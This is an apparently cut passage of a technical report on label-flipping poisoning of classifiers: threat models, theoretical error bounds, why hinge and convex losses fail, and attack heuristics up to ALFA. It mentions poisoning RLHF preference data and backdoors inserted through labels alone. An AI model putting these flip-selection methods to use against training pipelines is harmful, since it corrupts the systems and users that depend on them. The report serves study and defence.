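# Label-flipping attacks: how much a limited number of changed training labels can damage a classifier

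## What a label-flipping attack is and how its damage is measured

In a label-flipping attack, someone changes the labels of some of a machine-learning system's training examples but leaves the examples themselves unchanged. The system learns from the wrong labels and then makes mistakes it would otherwise have avoided. The attack is easiest where outsiders supply the labels. Webmail providers, for example, train their spam filters on users' reports that a message is spam or that the filter caught it by mistake.

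Spammers can use their own email accounts to report spam as "not spam". In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) reported from his work on Gmail's defences that the most advanced spammer groups regularly did this with huge amounts of spam to skew the filter. He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. His account is good evidence that people try this, but it doesn't show how well it works, because he gave no figure for how much extra spam got through.

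The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems in March 2025, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which tells the Gmail story a little differently. In that version the attackers "sent millions of emails" to poison the classifier, at around the time of a 2016 incident. The difference matters here, because sending mail adds new examples to the training data, whereas reporting mail changes the labels. Bursztein's account is first-hand and it is about the reports. (In practice the same gang may well have sent the spam and then vouched for it, which would make the real case a mixture.)

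In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) analysed four months of voting data from a large webmail provider and found that spammers used bots to vote "not spam" from hijacked accounts. The false votes let a spammer's IP addresses keep sending for longer. Their detection method flagged 1.1 million accounts as probably compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

Attackers can also reach training data by routes other than email. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, mention PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files that asked users to confirm or correct its verdicts. They also mention websites that pay workers to run spam campaigns. Researchers train detectors on data from these sites, and the sites' administrators can corrupt that data. Still, documented cases of false labelling are scarce.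 Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning hard to carry out in the real world, and of the three incidents they list, only the Gmail one plausibly involved labels. The other two are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users corrupted in under a day by talking to it, and a malware-scanning service to which someone submitted altered ransomware samples. All three attacks relied on the system continuing to learn from new data after release.

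### The classifiers under attack

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. It learns from a list of examples called a training set. Each example has features, such as which words an email contains, and a label giving the correct class. With two classes, the labels can be written as +1 and −1.

Most of the early work on label flipping attacked linear classifiers. A linear classifier gives each input $x$ a score, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Training sets $w$ and $b$. The inputs that score zero form the decision boundary, which is a straight line if there are two features and a hyperplane (a flat surface) if there are more. The product $y f(x)$ of the true label and the score is the example's margin, which is negative if the classifier gets the example wrong and large and positive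 if the example lies well on the correct side of the boundary.

Finding the boundary that makes the fewest mistakes is computationally hard, so learning algorithms minimise a more tractable penalty, called a surrogate loss. The support vector machine (SVM) uses the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - y f(x))$, which is zero for examples with a margin of at least 1 and increases linearly as the margin falls below 1. The SVM minimises the total hinge loss plus a term that keeps $w$ small, which favours a boundary with a wide gap on either side. Logistic regression, the other standard linear method, turns the score into a probability and uses a smooth loss, $\ln(1 + e^{-y f(x)})$, that behaves much like the hinge loss for badly misclassified examples.

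Flipping the label of a correctly classified example adds more hinge loss the further the example is from the boundary. Suppose an example has label +1 and score 2. Its margin is 2 and its loss is zero, so it doesn't affect the SVM's boundary. Flipping the label changes the margin to −2 and the loss to 3. If the score were 10, the loss after the flip would be 11. A count of mistakes would rise by 1 in both cases. A wrong label on an example that was easy to classify can therefore move the boundary much more than that count suggests, and an attacker can exploit this by choosing examples carefully.

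Straight boundaries do not suit all data. A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two examples, and it lets an SVM draw curved boundaries by scoring a new input according to its similarity to the training examples: $f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i k(x, x_i) + b$, where training sets the weights $\alpha_i$. The most common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, under which similarity fades quickly with distance, so that each training example mostly influences its own neighbourhood. The labels $y_i$ sit right there in the formula. With the weights held fixed, flipping one reverses what that example contributes to every prediction nearby. (Retraining then changes the weights as well, which is much of what makes the best set of flips hard to compute.)

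### What the attacker is trying to do

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by what they break. An availability breakdown stops a system from providing reliable service, while an integrity violation makes it produce the predictions the attacker wants. (This report does not cover privacy attacks, which extract information about the model or its training data.) Poisoning attacks, which interfere with training, can do either. Availability poisoning degrades the model on all inputs, while targeted poisoning changes its answers on a small number of chosen inputs.

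Backdoor poisoning is a kind of integrity violation. The attacker adds a pattern, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, to some training examples and gives them a false label. The model learns to associate the patch with that label, and later misclassifies any image that carries the patch. In this form of the attack, the attacker has to alter inputs both during training and after deployment. However, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, cite 2023 work by Jha and colleagues that inserted a backdoor through the choice of training labels alone.

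Most research on label flipping assumes an availability attack, in which the attacker wants to cause as many errors as possible, of any kind. The Gmail spammers wanted only to have spam classified as legitimate mail, and gained nothing if the filter also blocked legitimate messages. *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, 2012) describes the reverse case, in which an attacker flags every legitimate message as spam while the provider is collecting training data. The resulting filter may block all legitimate mail.

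### What changing only labels rules out

The NIST glossary defines label flipping as data poisoning by an adversary who "is restricted to changing the training labels". In El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's threat model, the attacker cannot alter features, inject new examples, delete honest ones or interfere with the training algorithm.

Attackers who aren't limited to changing labels can also do damage through the content of training examples. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, made the SpamBayes filter useless with access to 1% of its training messages. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) explains that the attacker fills spam messages with words common in ordinary correspondence, so the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam. The messages are correctly labeled as spam, and the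 harm comes entirely from their content. Biggio and colleagues (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks Against Support Vector Machines*, used gradient ascent, which increases a quantity through many small adjustments, to construct the training examples that would most increase an SVM's error.

A label-flipping attacker can change only the labels of examples already in the training set. With two classes, each example has exactly one wrong label, so the attacker chooses only which examples to flip. With more than two classes, they also choose which wrong label to use. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi describe this limitation in terms of gradients, the directions in which each training step moves the model. An attacker who can submit arbitrary gradients can move the model anywhere, but relabeling existing examples gives only a finite set of gradients to choose from.

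Goldblum and colleagues point out that label flipping has a practical advantage for attackers. It leaves no strange-looking artefacts in the data, because the emails or images themselves don't change. But anyone who reads an email next to its flipped label can see that the label is wrong, which is not true of the SpamBayes attack. NIST suggests that a simple label-flipping attack "may require a large percentage of poisoning samples" to ruin a model's availability.

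### The flip budget

An attacker who could change every label could teach the classifier anything, so measuring the damage only makes sense when the number of changes is limited. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues use the simplest limit, a maximum of $L$ changed labels, fixed in advance. For $n$ training examples, the flip rate is $L/n$.

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert's version allows some flips to cost more than others. Let $z_i$ be 1 if the attacker flips the label of example $i$ and 0 otherwise, so that the new label is $y_i' = y_i(1 - 2z_i)$. Flipping example $i$ costs $c_i$, and the total may not exceed $C$:

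$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i z_i \le C, \qquad z_i \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The attacker looks for the $z$ that satisfies this constraint and gives the retrained classifier the largest loss on test data. The costs can represent risk as well as money. A labeller is more likely to be caught for calling an obvious phishing email harmless than for misjudging a borderline newsletter, so a cautious attacker would assign a higher cost to the first flip. But Xiao, Xiao and Eckert set every cost to 1 in their experiments, which reduces $C$ to $L$, and Xiao, Biggio and colleagues assume equal costs from the start. Both sets of results therefore apply to an attacker who ignores how suspicious each flip looks.

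A separate limit is how much of the data the attacker can reach, which El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi call write access. They use $k$ for the share of examples that the attacker could relabel and $b$ for the share of those that the attacker may actually change, so the overall flip rate is at most $\rho = kb$. Two attackers with the same maximum flip rate can have different amounts of choice over which labels to flip. With 1,000 examples, an attacker with $k = 0.1$ and $b = 1$ can flip all 100 labels within reach, while one with $k = 0.5$ and $b = 0.2$ can also flip 100 but can choose them from 500.

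In a deployed system, an attacker's budget depends on how the operator collects labels. Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute. An attacker can then contribute at most the per-user limit times the number of accounts they control. Spammers could get around this limit by using hijacked accounts, like those in Ramachandran and colleagues' data.

### What the attacker knows

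Security researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's details, black-box if they know little or nothing, and grey-box if they know something in between. Random flips require no knowledge of the system, which is presumably why NIST classifies simple label flipping as a black-box attack. Optimised flips, where the attacker selects the examples that will do the most harm, require much more knowledge.

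Most published attacks assume a well-informed attacker. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues assume the attacker has perfect knowledge of the system and the training data, and leave attackers with limited knowledge to future work. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi assume the attacker can read the model's parameters at every pass through the data. They also outline a more realistic attack, in which the attacker trains a stand-in model on the examples they can access, finds the flips that would damage it most, and hopes the same flips damage the real model. Goldblum and colleagues list attacks with limited information about the dataset as an open problem for the field.

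Assuming that the attacker has full knowledge is probably unrealistic for predicting what a spam gang will manage next month, but it makes sense for studying the worst case, since extra knowledge never makes the best available attack weaker. An experiment only establishes that at least so much damage is possible with a given budget, because someone may later find a better choice of flips. Ruling out a better attack takes a proof, usually called a certificate, that no set of flips within the budget can change a given prediction. The true worst case lies between the damage that attacks have achieved and the damage that proofs have ruled out.

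### How to count the damage

To measure the damage, researchers first train the classifier on the original labels and find its clean test error, the share of unseen, correctly labelled examples that it gets wrong. They then flip some of the training labels, retrain from scratch and measure the error again on the same test examples. The test labels have to stay correct, because otherwise a prediction that matched the attacker's wrong label would count as correct.

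In one experiment, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues trained an SVM with an RBF kernel to separate two artificial classes divided by a parabolic border. When they flipped 20 of the 200 training labels, the test error rose from 2.5% to 21.75%. The SVM misclassified 20 of the 800 test examples before the attack and 174 after. One can report the damage as an increase of 19.25 percentage points or as 8.7 times as many errors.

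The two figures can rank attacks differently. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert flipped 20 of 100 labels on two artificial datasets, again with an RBF kernel:

| Data | Error before | Error after | Increase | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight border | 3.2% | 32.4% | 29.2 points | 10.1 |
| Parabolic border | 5.1% | 40.8% | 35.7 points | 8.0 |

The attack did more harm on the first dataset when measured by ratio, but more on the second when measured in percentage points. Ratios make attacks on nearly perfect classifiers look more damaging, because a rise from 0.1% to 1% error is a tenfold increase that many users would never notice. Percentage points better show how many extra mistakes people will encounter. It is safest to report the error before and after the attack so that readers can calculate the ratio themselves.

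Small differences in error rate may be due to chance. With 800 test examples and an error rate near 20%, the choice of test examples alone gives a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, and the choice of training examples adds more variation. This is why Xiao, Xiao and Eckert averaged their results on real data over 60 repetitions.

On a test set with equal numbers of two classes, coin-flipping gets 50% wrong. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert treat this as the worst an attacker can do. Some of the attacks they tried pushed the error above 50%, which they note "regains the predictive power" of the SVM, because reversing all the answers of a classifier that is wrong 60% of the time makes it wrong 40% of the time. This helps only if the operator knows that the error has passed 50%. Otherwise the answers won't be reversed, and users are worse off at 60% than at 50%. To notice, the operator needs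 some examples with trustworthy labels, and could have used those to spot the trouble earlier.

The 50% mark also applies only to balanced two-class tests. With ten equally common classes, as in the handwritten-digit data that El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi use, guessing gets 90% wrong. If 95% of a test set is legitimate mail, a filter that lets everything through has an error rate of 5% but catches no spam.

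Finally, one can choose a level of damage and count the flips needed to cause it. On a9a, a standard benchmark dataset, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert had to flip 31.5% of 200 training labels at random before an RBF-kernel SVM did no better than guessing. When they optimised the choice of labels, they needed to flip 12.0%.

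## How much error a given share of flipped labels can cause in theory

Flipping labels at random is a poor way to attack a classifier, and a short calculation explains why. Suppose that chance flips each training label with probability $r$, the flip rate, and take any rule for classifying examples whose clean test error is $e$. The rule disagrees with a training label in two cases: the rule is wrong and the label is intact, which has probability $(1-r)e$, or the rule is right and the label is flipped, which has probability $r(1-e)$. Together that makes

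$$(1-r)e + r(1-e) = r + (1-2r)e.$$

If $r$ is below one half, $1-2r$ is positive, so a rule with less clean error also has fewer expected disagreements with the flipped data. At a flip rate of 10%, a perfect rule disagrees with 10% of the labels, a rule with 5% error disagrees with 14%, and a rule with 20% error disagrees with 26%. The flips make every good rule look worse but don't change the order, so a learner that picks the rule with the fewest training errors will still pick a good one, given enough data. Angluin and Laird introduced this model in 1988 as the "Classification Noise Process", and later authors usually call it random classification noise. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, points out that the order stays the same even if no candidate rule is perfect.

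"Enough data" does get more expensive. The gap between a perfect rule and one with error $\varepsilon$ shrinks from $\varepsilon$ to $(1-2r)\varepsilon$, and the number of examples it takes to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of the gap. So the flips multiply the bill by $1/(1-2r)^2$, which is about 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 6.25 at 30% and 25 at 40%. If the learner chooses among $H$ candidate rules and one of them is correct, then

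$$m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2 (1-2r)^2} \ln \frac{2H}{\delta}$$

examples are enough to get an error below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. (Theorists call a guarantee of this shape "probably approximately correct", or PAC.) With a million candidate rules, a target error of 5% and a 1% chance of failure, the formula asks for about 15,300 examples if there are no flips, 23,900 at a flip rate of 10% and 382,000 at 40%. These are sufficient numbers, not necessary ones, and Laird later found a bound that grows only with $1/\varepsilon$.

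In the a9a experiment described earlier, randomly flipping 31.5% of the labels made an SVM no better than guessing. That doesn't contradict the calculation, because the SVM had only 200 training examples and minimised the hinge loss instead of the number of errors.

The same formula lets the operator estimate the flip rate. A perfect rule disagrees with a share $r$ of the labels, so the lowest disagreement rate among the candidates on a large sample is close to $r$. Angluin and Laird's procedure tries 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on as upper limits on $r$, with a larger sample each time, and stops at the first limit that the data support.

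### When chance picks the examples and an adversary picks the labels

Real labelling errors are rarely uniform, since people mislabel a borderline newsletter more often than an obvious phishing email. Massart noise allows for this by giving each input $x$ its own flip probability $r(x)$, requiring only that all of these stay below some limit under one half. A mistake by the rule on input $x$ now adds $1-2r(x)$ to its expected disagreements with the noisy labels. Mistakes on noisier inputs therefore count for less, and an imperfect rule can have more expected disagreements than another that makes more mistakes. The perfect rule still has the fewest, because every mistake adds a positive amount.

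Malicious classification noise brings in an adversary. Chance selects each example with probability $r$, and the adversary then decides whether to flip its label, knowing all the earlier examples and what happened to them. This sounds much worse than random noise, but Sloan proved that the number of examples given by the formula above is still sufficient. Diochnos sets out the proof, which is short. Start with data in which every selected label is flipped, which is just random classification noise, and let the adversary restore some of the labels. Each restored label removes one disagreement from the perfect rule's count and at most one from any other rule's count, so the perfect rule's lead over a bad rule never shrinks. As far as this guarantee goes, the adversary gains nothing by being selective. (An adversary who flips each selected label with a suitable probability can also imitate Massart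 noise, so the guarantee covers that as well.)

Sloan's theorem therefore applies to attackers who can reach only a random selection of the training examples, as long as they can reach fewer than half. However many of those labels they flip, a learner that counts errors can tolerate the flips if it has enough data. Spammers are usually in a stronger position because they can send their own messages to accounts they control, and so choose which examples they can relabel.

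Diochnos also distinguishes noise from poisoning by who picks the examples. In a noise model, chance determines which examples can be tampered with and there is no preset budget, whereas a poisoning adversary has a budget and chooses which examples to change. Optimised label flips are therefore poisoning, and the reassuring results above do not apply to them.

### When the adversary picks the examples

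If an attacker flips any 100 of 1,000 training labels, a learner that picks the rule with the fewest training errors will get at most 20% of the training examples wrong, judged by their correct labels. This bound assumes that the correct rule is among the candidates. The correct rule disagrees with exactly 100 of the labels after the attack, so the learned rule disagrees with at most 100. Wherever the two rules give different answers, at least one of them must disagree with the label, so they differ on at most 200 examples. With enough data, the learned rule's error on unseen examples will not be much higher than 20%.

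So the error is at most about twice the flip rate $r$, whichever labels the attacker flips. If the best candidate rule has an error of $e_0$, the same reasoning gives an upper bound of $2r + e_0$. The bound is of little use once the flip rate reaches 25%, because $2r$ is then 50%, the error rate of random guessing on two balanced classes.

In general, no learner that has to output a fixed rule can guarantee an error below $2r$. The argument goes back to *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002). Suppose 200 of the 1,000 training emails are copies of one newsletter, and two plausible rules disagree only about whether that newsletter is spam. If it is spam, the attacker flips 100 of its labels to "legitimate". If it is legitimate, the attacker flips 100 to "spam". Either way the learner gets 100 copies with each label, so it can't tell the two cases apart. Whichever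 rule it chooses is wrong in one of them. Since the newsletter makes up 20% of future mail, the error in that case is 20%, twice the 10% of labels that were flipped. Collecting ten times as much data doesn't help if the attacker can still flip the same share of labels.

The learner could instead toss a coin each time the newsletter arrives. It would then misclassify about half of the copies in either situation, an error of 10%. Any other probability would give a higher error in one of the two situations. In *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, Blanc (2026) proved in general that, against an adversary who picks which labels to flip, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is $2r$ with deterministic rules and $r$ with randomised ones. He also showed that a deterministic rule can achieve an error near $r$ unless some inputs are very common, like the newsletter. If every input is rare, the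 learner can toss the coin once per input and fix the results in advance, and the mistakes average out.

The number of examples Blanc's method needs grows roughly with $1/\varepsilon^4$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error allowed on top of $r$. The method also repeatedly calls a subroutine that finds the rule with the fewest errors on a given dataset. For many kinds of rule, nobody knows an efficient way to do this.

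A learner that only minimises training errors can lose the full $2r$ in accuracy even if every input is rare. Diochnos gives an example using symmetric functions, which classify a string of zeros and ones by its number of ones. To minimise training errors, the learner groups the strings by their number of ones and gives each group its majority label. Suppose there are 10,000 training examples, with 20 in each group. The attacker picks 50 groups and flips 11 of the 20 labels in each. That takes 550 flips, a flip rate of 5.5%, and the learned rule is then wrong about all 50 groups, or 10% of inputs. With more examples per group, the attacker needs to flip only slightly more than half the labels in each group it targets, so a budget just over $\varepsilon/2$ can force an error of at least $\varepsilon$.

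The example breaks one assumption of Sloan's theorem, that chance picks which examples the attacker can relabel. The other assumptions hold: the correct rule is among the candidates, the attacker changes only labels, and the flip rate is well below one half. Had chance picked 5.5% of the examples, the attacker could have flipped about one label in each group of 20, which would not have changed the majorities. Diochnos calls such an attack catastrophic for this kind of learner. That is fair in that no amount of data restores the guarantee, but the error is still within twice the flip rate. The operator would also be misled about the attack, because the learned rule disagrees with only 450 labels and the correct one with 550.

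### What the older lower bounds assume

Xiao and colleagues, introducing their SVM attacks, cite two lower bounds on test error from this literature, $r/(1-r)$ for "stochastic" label noise and $2r$ for adversarial label noise. At a flip rate of 10%, these are 11.1% and 20%. Both bounds come from papers in which the adversary can change features as well as labels, and only the second also holds for label flipping.

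The figure $r/(1-r)$ comes from Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. In their model, the adversary can act only on randomly chosen examples, but can replace each of those with any input and any label. They proved that no learner can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ if the noise rate is $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ or more, which is the same bound rearranged. In Diochnos's simplified version of the proof, two rules disagree about a single input, which makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the honest data. At every opportunity, the adversary inserts another copy of that input with the wrong label. Once $r = (1-r)\varepsilon$, the wrong copies are as common as the right ones, and the learner has no way to distinguish the correct rule from the other.

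An adversary who can only flip labels cannot add copies of an example. If chance picks the examples, the adversary can flip about a share $r$ of the existing copies, which leaves a correct majority as long as $r$ is below one half. Given enough data, the error floor for stochastic label noise is therefore zero, not $r/(1-r)$. Kearns and Li treat label noise as a separate and more benign model, in which learners can tolerate rates approaching one half. They recover the limit $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ for label noise only when the learner sees examples of a single class.

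Bshouty and colleagues proved the $2r$ bound for an adversary who sees the whole sample and replaces a share of the examples with anything they like. The newsletter argument needs only label flips, so the bound still holds when the adversary can only change labels, and Blanc states it for that case. The bound concerns what a learner can guarantee across all possible data. On easy data, even the best attack with a 10% budget may cause far less than 20% error.

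The table gives the lowest error a learner can guarantee in each model, assuming that data is unlimited, one of the candidate rules is correct, and $r$ is small enough for the figures to make sense. Theorists call a model "nasty" when the adversary picks the examples.

| Model | Who picks the examples | What can change | Fixed rule | Randomised rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Chance | Label | Near 0 | Near 0 |
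| Massart noise | Chance, at rates that depend on the input | Label | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Malicious classification noise | Chance | Label | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Malicious noise | Chance | Features and label | $r/(1-r)$ | $\frac{1}{2} \cdot r/(1-r)$ |
| Nasty classification noise | Adversary | Label | $2r$ | $r$ |
| Nasty noise | Adversary | Features and label | $2r$ | $1.5r$ |

If the adversary can already choose which examples to corrupt, letting it rewrite features as well doesn't increase the worst-case error of a fixed rule. With a randomised rule, it raises the error floor from $r$ to $1.5r$, although Blanc shows that a learner who knows how honest inputs are distributed can get back to $r$. The near-zero entries don't take computing time into account, but according to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), researchers can adapt many efficient learning algorithms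 to random label noise at any rate below one half.

### Why surrogate losses can do far worse

The $2r$ ceiling applies to a learner that minimises the number of training errors, but hardly anyone trains classifiers that way in practice. Angluin and Laird showed that this minimisation is NP-hard even for rules as simple as "these features must all be present". For linear classifiers, Talwar (2020), in *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization*, cites results showing that even roughly approximating the lowest error is hard in the worst case. SVMs and logistic regression avoid this difficulty by minimising a surrogate loss, but the $2r$ ceiling then no longer applies.

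A small example with one feature shows how badly this can go. Put 45 examples at $x = 1$ and 5 at $x = 10$, all with the label +1, and put their mirror images at $-1$ and $-10$ with the label −1. The classifier is $f(x) = wx$, so any positive $w$ classifies all 100 examples correctly. Now flip the labels of the 10 far examples. The 90 near examples have a margin of $w$ and the 10 far ones have a margin of $-10w$, measured against their new labels, so the total hinge loss is

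$$90\max(0, 1-w) + 10\max(0, 1+10w).$$

| $w$ | Loss from near examples | Loss from far examples | Total | Clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 110 | 110 | 0% |
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 | No prediction |
| −0.1 | 99 | 0 | 99 | 100% |

The minimum is at $w = -0.1$, where the classifier gets every example wrong even though only 10% of the labels were flipped. A learner that minimized the number of training errors would have chosen a positive $w$, because it disagrees with 10 labels while a negative $w$ disagrees with 90.

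The flipped far examples outweigh the near ones because hinge loss grows with distance. Around $w = 0$, each near example pulls $w$ up with a strength of 1 and each flipped far example pulls it down with a strength of 10, so the totals are 90 up and 100 down. If the far examples are at distance $D$ and make up a share $r$ of the data, flipping all of them reverses the classifier when $rD > 1 - r$. This takes a flip rate of just over 9% at $D = 10$ and just under 1% at $D = 100$. No fixed multiple of the flip rate caps the damage for all datasets.

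Regularisation doesn't help here. The SVM's penalty on large weights has no slope at $w = 0$, so it shrinks $w$ towards zero but leaves it negative. Logistic loss and any other smooth, convex loss that is decreasing at a margin of zero fail in the same way. All the examples have the same margin at $w = 0$, so how strongly each one influences the sign of $w$ depends only on its distance.

Random flips do no harm in this example. On average, ten of them would hit nine near examples and one far one, leaving a total pull of 171 upwards and 19 downwards. The hinge loss is then lowest at $w = 1$, which classifies every example correctly. With more features, though, even random flips can make minimising a convex loss fail. Talwar reports that Long and Servedio showed random classification noise breaks a large class of boosting algorithms, which combine many weak classifiers by minimising such a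 loss. For Massart noise, *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2019) gives two-dimensional examples where minimising a convex loss always produces an error of about $r/\gamma$, or 50% if that is smaller. Here $r$ is the noise level and $\gamma$ is the width of the empty gap beside the best boundary, after scaling the data so that no point is more than distance 1 from the origin.

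The ratio $r/\gamma$ also appears in error bounds for adversarial flips. According to Talwar, Long and Servedio proved that a convex loss can't guarantee error below order $r/\gamma$ on data with a gap of $\gamma$, and Ben-David and colleagues proved that hinge loss roughly achieves this bound. Without a gap, any convex loss can fail badly at a small flip rate. In the one-feature example, scaling puts the near points at 0.1, so $\gamma$ is 0.1 and $r/\gamma$ is 1, which matches the total failure.

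Such failures can occur even when the data are not contrived. *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (2020) shows this for a standard Gaussian, one of the best-behaved distributions, with an adversary who flips the labels of points far from the origin. The best linear rule then disagrees with a share $r$ of the labels, but every convex loss leads to an error of at least the order of $r\sqrt{\log(1/r)}$. At a flip rate of 1%, the extra factor $\sqrt{\log(1/r)}$ is only about 2.1, before an unspecified constant, because Gaussian data contain few distant points for the attacker to use. For distributions with somewhat heavier tails, the factor can rise to $\log(1/r)$, or 4.6 at the same flip rate. The size of the failure therefore depends heavily on how many outlying examples the attacker can find.

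Talwar proves that hinge loss tolerates flipped labels well on some kinds of data. He assumes that each class is spread about equally in all directions with thin tails, and that the gap $\gamma$ is at least some constant divided by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of features. An adversary can then flip any labels they choose, up to some constant share, and the clean error still falls towards zero as $d$ grows, so it can be far below the flip rate. Examples spread over many dimensions mostly lie in different directions, so $k$ flipped examples have a combined pull of only about $k/\sqrt{d}$ in any one direction, which is too little to overcome the correctly labelled majority. An adversary who could also change the features would line the examples up and get a pull of $k$, and Talwar's guarantee then covers only a share of corrupted examples proportional to $\gamma$.

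The theorem doesn't specify how large the tolerable share is, and Talwar leaves SVMs with kernels as an open question. The assumption about spread is also strong for data like email, where a few features appear in many messages and the rest are much less common. Flipped examples that share a strong feature can pull the classifier in the same direction, as the ten far points did.

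## How attackers choose which labels to flip

In the one-feature example, the ten far points were obviously the ones to flip. Real data has many features, so an attacker has to search for the labels that would do the most damage if flipped. The search is hard because the learner trains after the attack, on the altered labels. If an attacker picks flips by studying the current classifier, the retrained one may have a quite different boundary.

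Xiao, Xiao and Eckert write this as a problem with two levels, one inside the other:

$$\max_{z}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in T}\ell\big(y, f_z(x)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad f_z = \arg\min_{f}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(y_i', f(x_i)\big)+\lambda\|f\|^2 .$$

In this bilevel problem, the inner level, on the right, is ordinary training. The learner takes the altered labels $y_i' = y_i(1-2z_i)$ and finds the classifier $f_z$ that minimizes the total loss $\ell$ plus a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights. At the outer level, the attacker looks for the $z$ within the flip budget whose classifier has the largest loss on the correctly labelled test examples $T$. To evaluate even one set of flips, the attacker has to train a classifier on the altered labels.

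The attacker rarely has the test examples, so they also need a substitute for them. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues use the training examples with their original labels for this. In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) assume the attacker has a separate validation set from the same source as the training data.

### Why the best flips are hard to find

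There are more than $7 \times 10^{30}$ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tried to check them all on a 12-core workstation and gave up after a month. At a billion retrainings a second, the job would take about 240 trillion years. (Tiny budgets are no trouble: 300 examples contain only 44,850 pairs.)

A cleverer search could skip most of the possible sets of labels, but no known search is always fast. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) credits Jeroslow (1985) with the result that bilevel problems are NP-hard even when both levels are linear. A fast method for every case of an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for many other problems that have none known today. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues state that their version of the label-flipping problem is NP-hard too. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded*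 (2022) repeats this and adds that random flips can do far less damage than the best choice of flips.

Much of the difficulty in choosing which labels to flip comes from retraining, because a flip can change how much each training example counts. The choice is easier for an SVM with a strong enough penalty on large weights, since training then gives every example the same coefficient $\alpha_i$ whatever the labels are. The score of an input is then a sum of contributions, one from each training example, and flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution. Suppose the contributions are 4, 3, 3, 2 and −2, which add up to 10. Flipping the label with the largest contribution lowers the sum to 2, so no single flip can change the prediction. Also flipping one of the 3s lowers it to −4, which does change the prediction. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles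 against Label Poisoning* (2026) proves that, in this special case, flipping labels in order from the largest contribution down always finds the smallest set of flips that changes the prediction.

Sorting works there because the attacker cares about only one prediction. An example that contributes a lot to one input's score may contribute nothing to another's, so an attacker who wants many errors has to find one set of flips that causes all of them. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) describes a similar difficulty for language models trained on people's preferences between answers. In that attack, each flip shifts the training gradient by a fixed vector, so the flips don't interact. But the attacker has to find a set of shifts that add up to a target vector, which is a many-dimensional version of the NP-hard subset-sum problem.

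For small problems, the worst possible attack can be computed exactly. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) rewrites the two-level problem for kernel SVMs exactly as a mixed-integer linear programme, which has a linear objective, linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. Standard software can often solve such a programme without trying every combination. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) encodes every step of gradient training, for a fixed starting point and data order, in a harder kind of programme whose constraints can also multiply variables together. Solving it to optimality finds the most damaging attack and proves that none is worse, but the paper achieved this only for small, linear models.

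Everyone else takes shortcuts and may miss a better set of flips.

### Random, nearest and furthest

Random flipping is one of three rules that need hardly any computation. It picks examples by chance, so it imitates careless labelling with no attacker. In published comparisons it is often a little stronger than careless labelling, because Xiao, Biggio and colleagues kept the most damaging of 10 random draws for each test.

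The nearest-first strategy flips the labels of the examples closest to the decision boundary. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert compare this to a thoughtless labeller who gets the difficult cases wrong. They expected it to do little harm, since SVMs are built to tolerate some examples on the wrong side of the boundary. These flips also change the hinge loss very little. An example with a margin of 0.1 has a loss of 0.9 before the flip and 1.1 after it, so the boundary should barely move.

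Furthest-first does the opposite. It imitates a malicious labeller who mislabels the easy cases, where a flip adds the most hinge loss. This rule reversed the classifier in the one-feature example.

Both distance rules require a classifier trained on the original data, and neither accounts for how retraining on the flipped labels will change it. Furthest-first can therefore waste flips. With an RBF kernel, a distant example mostly influences its own neighbourhood, so flipping its label may produce a small pocket of errors and leave the rest of the boundary unchanged. Consistent with this, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues found that furthest-first did rather well against linear SVMs and poorly against RBF ones.

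### ALFA

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert called their method ALFA, for Adversarial Label Flips Attack. It gets round the two-level problem by changing the goal. Instead of looking for the labels that give the highest test loss, it looks for labels on which the original classifier $f$ has a high loss but a classifier trained on them, $f_z$, has a low one:

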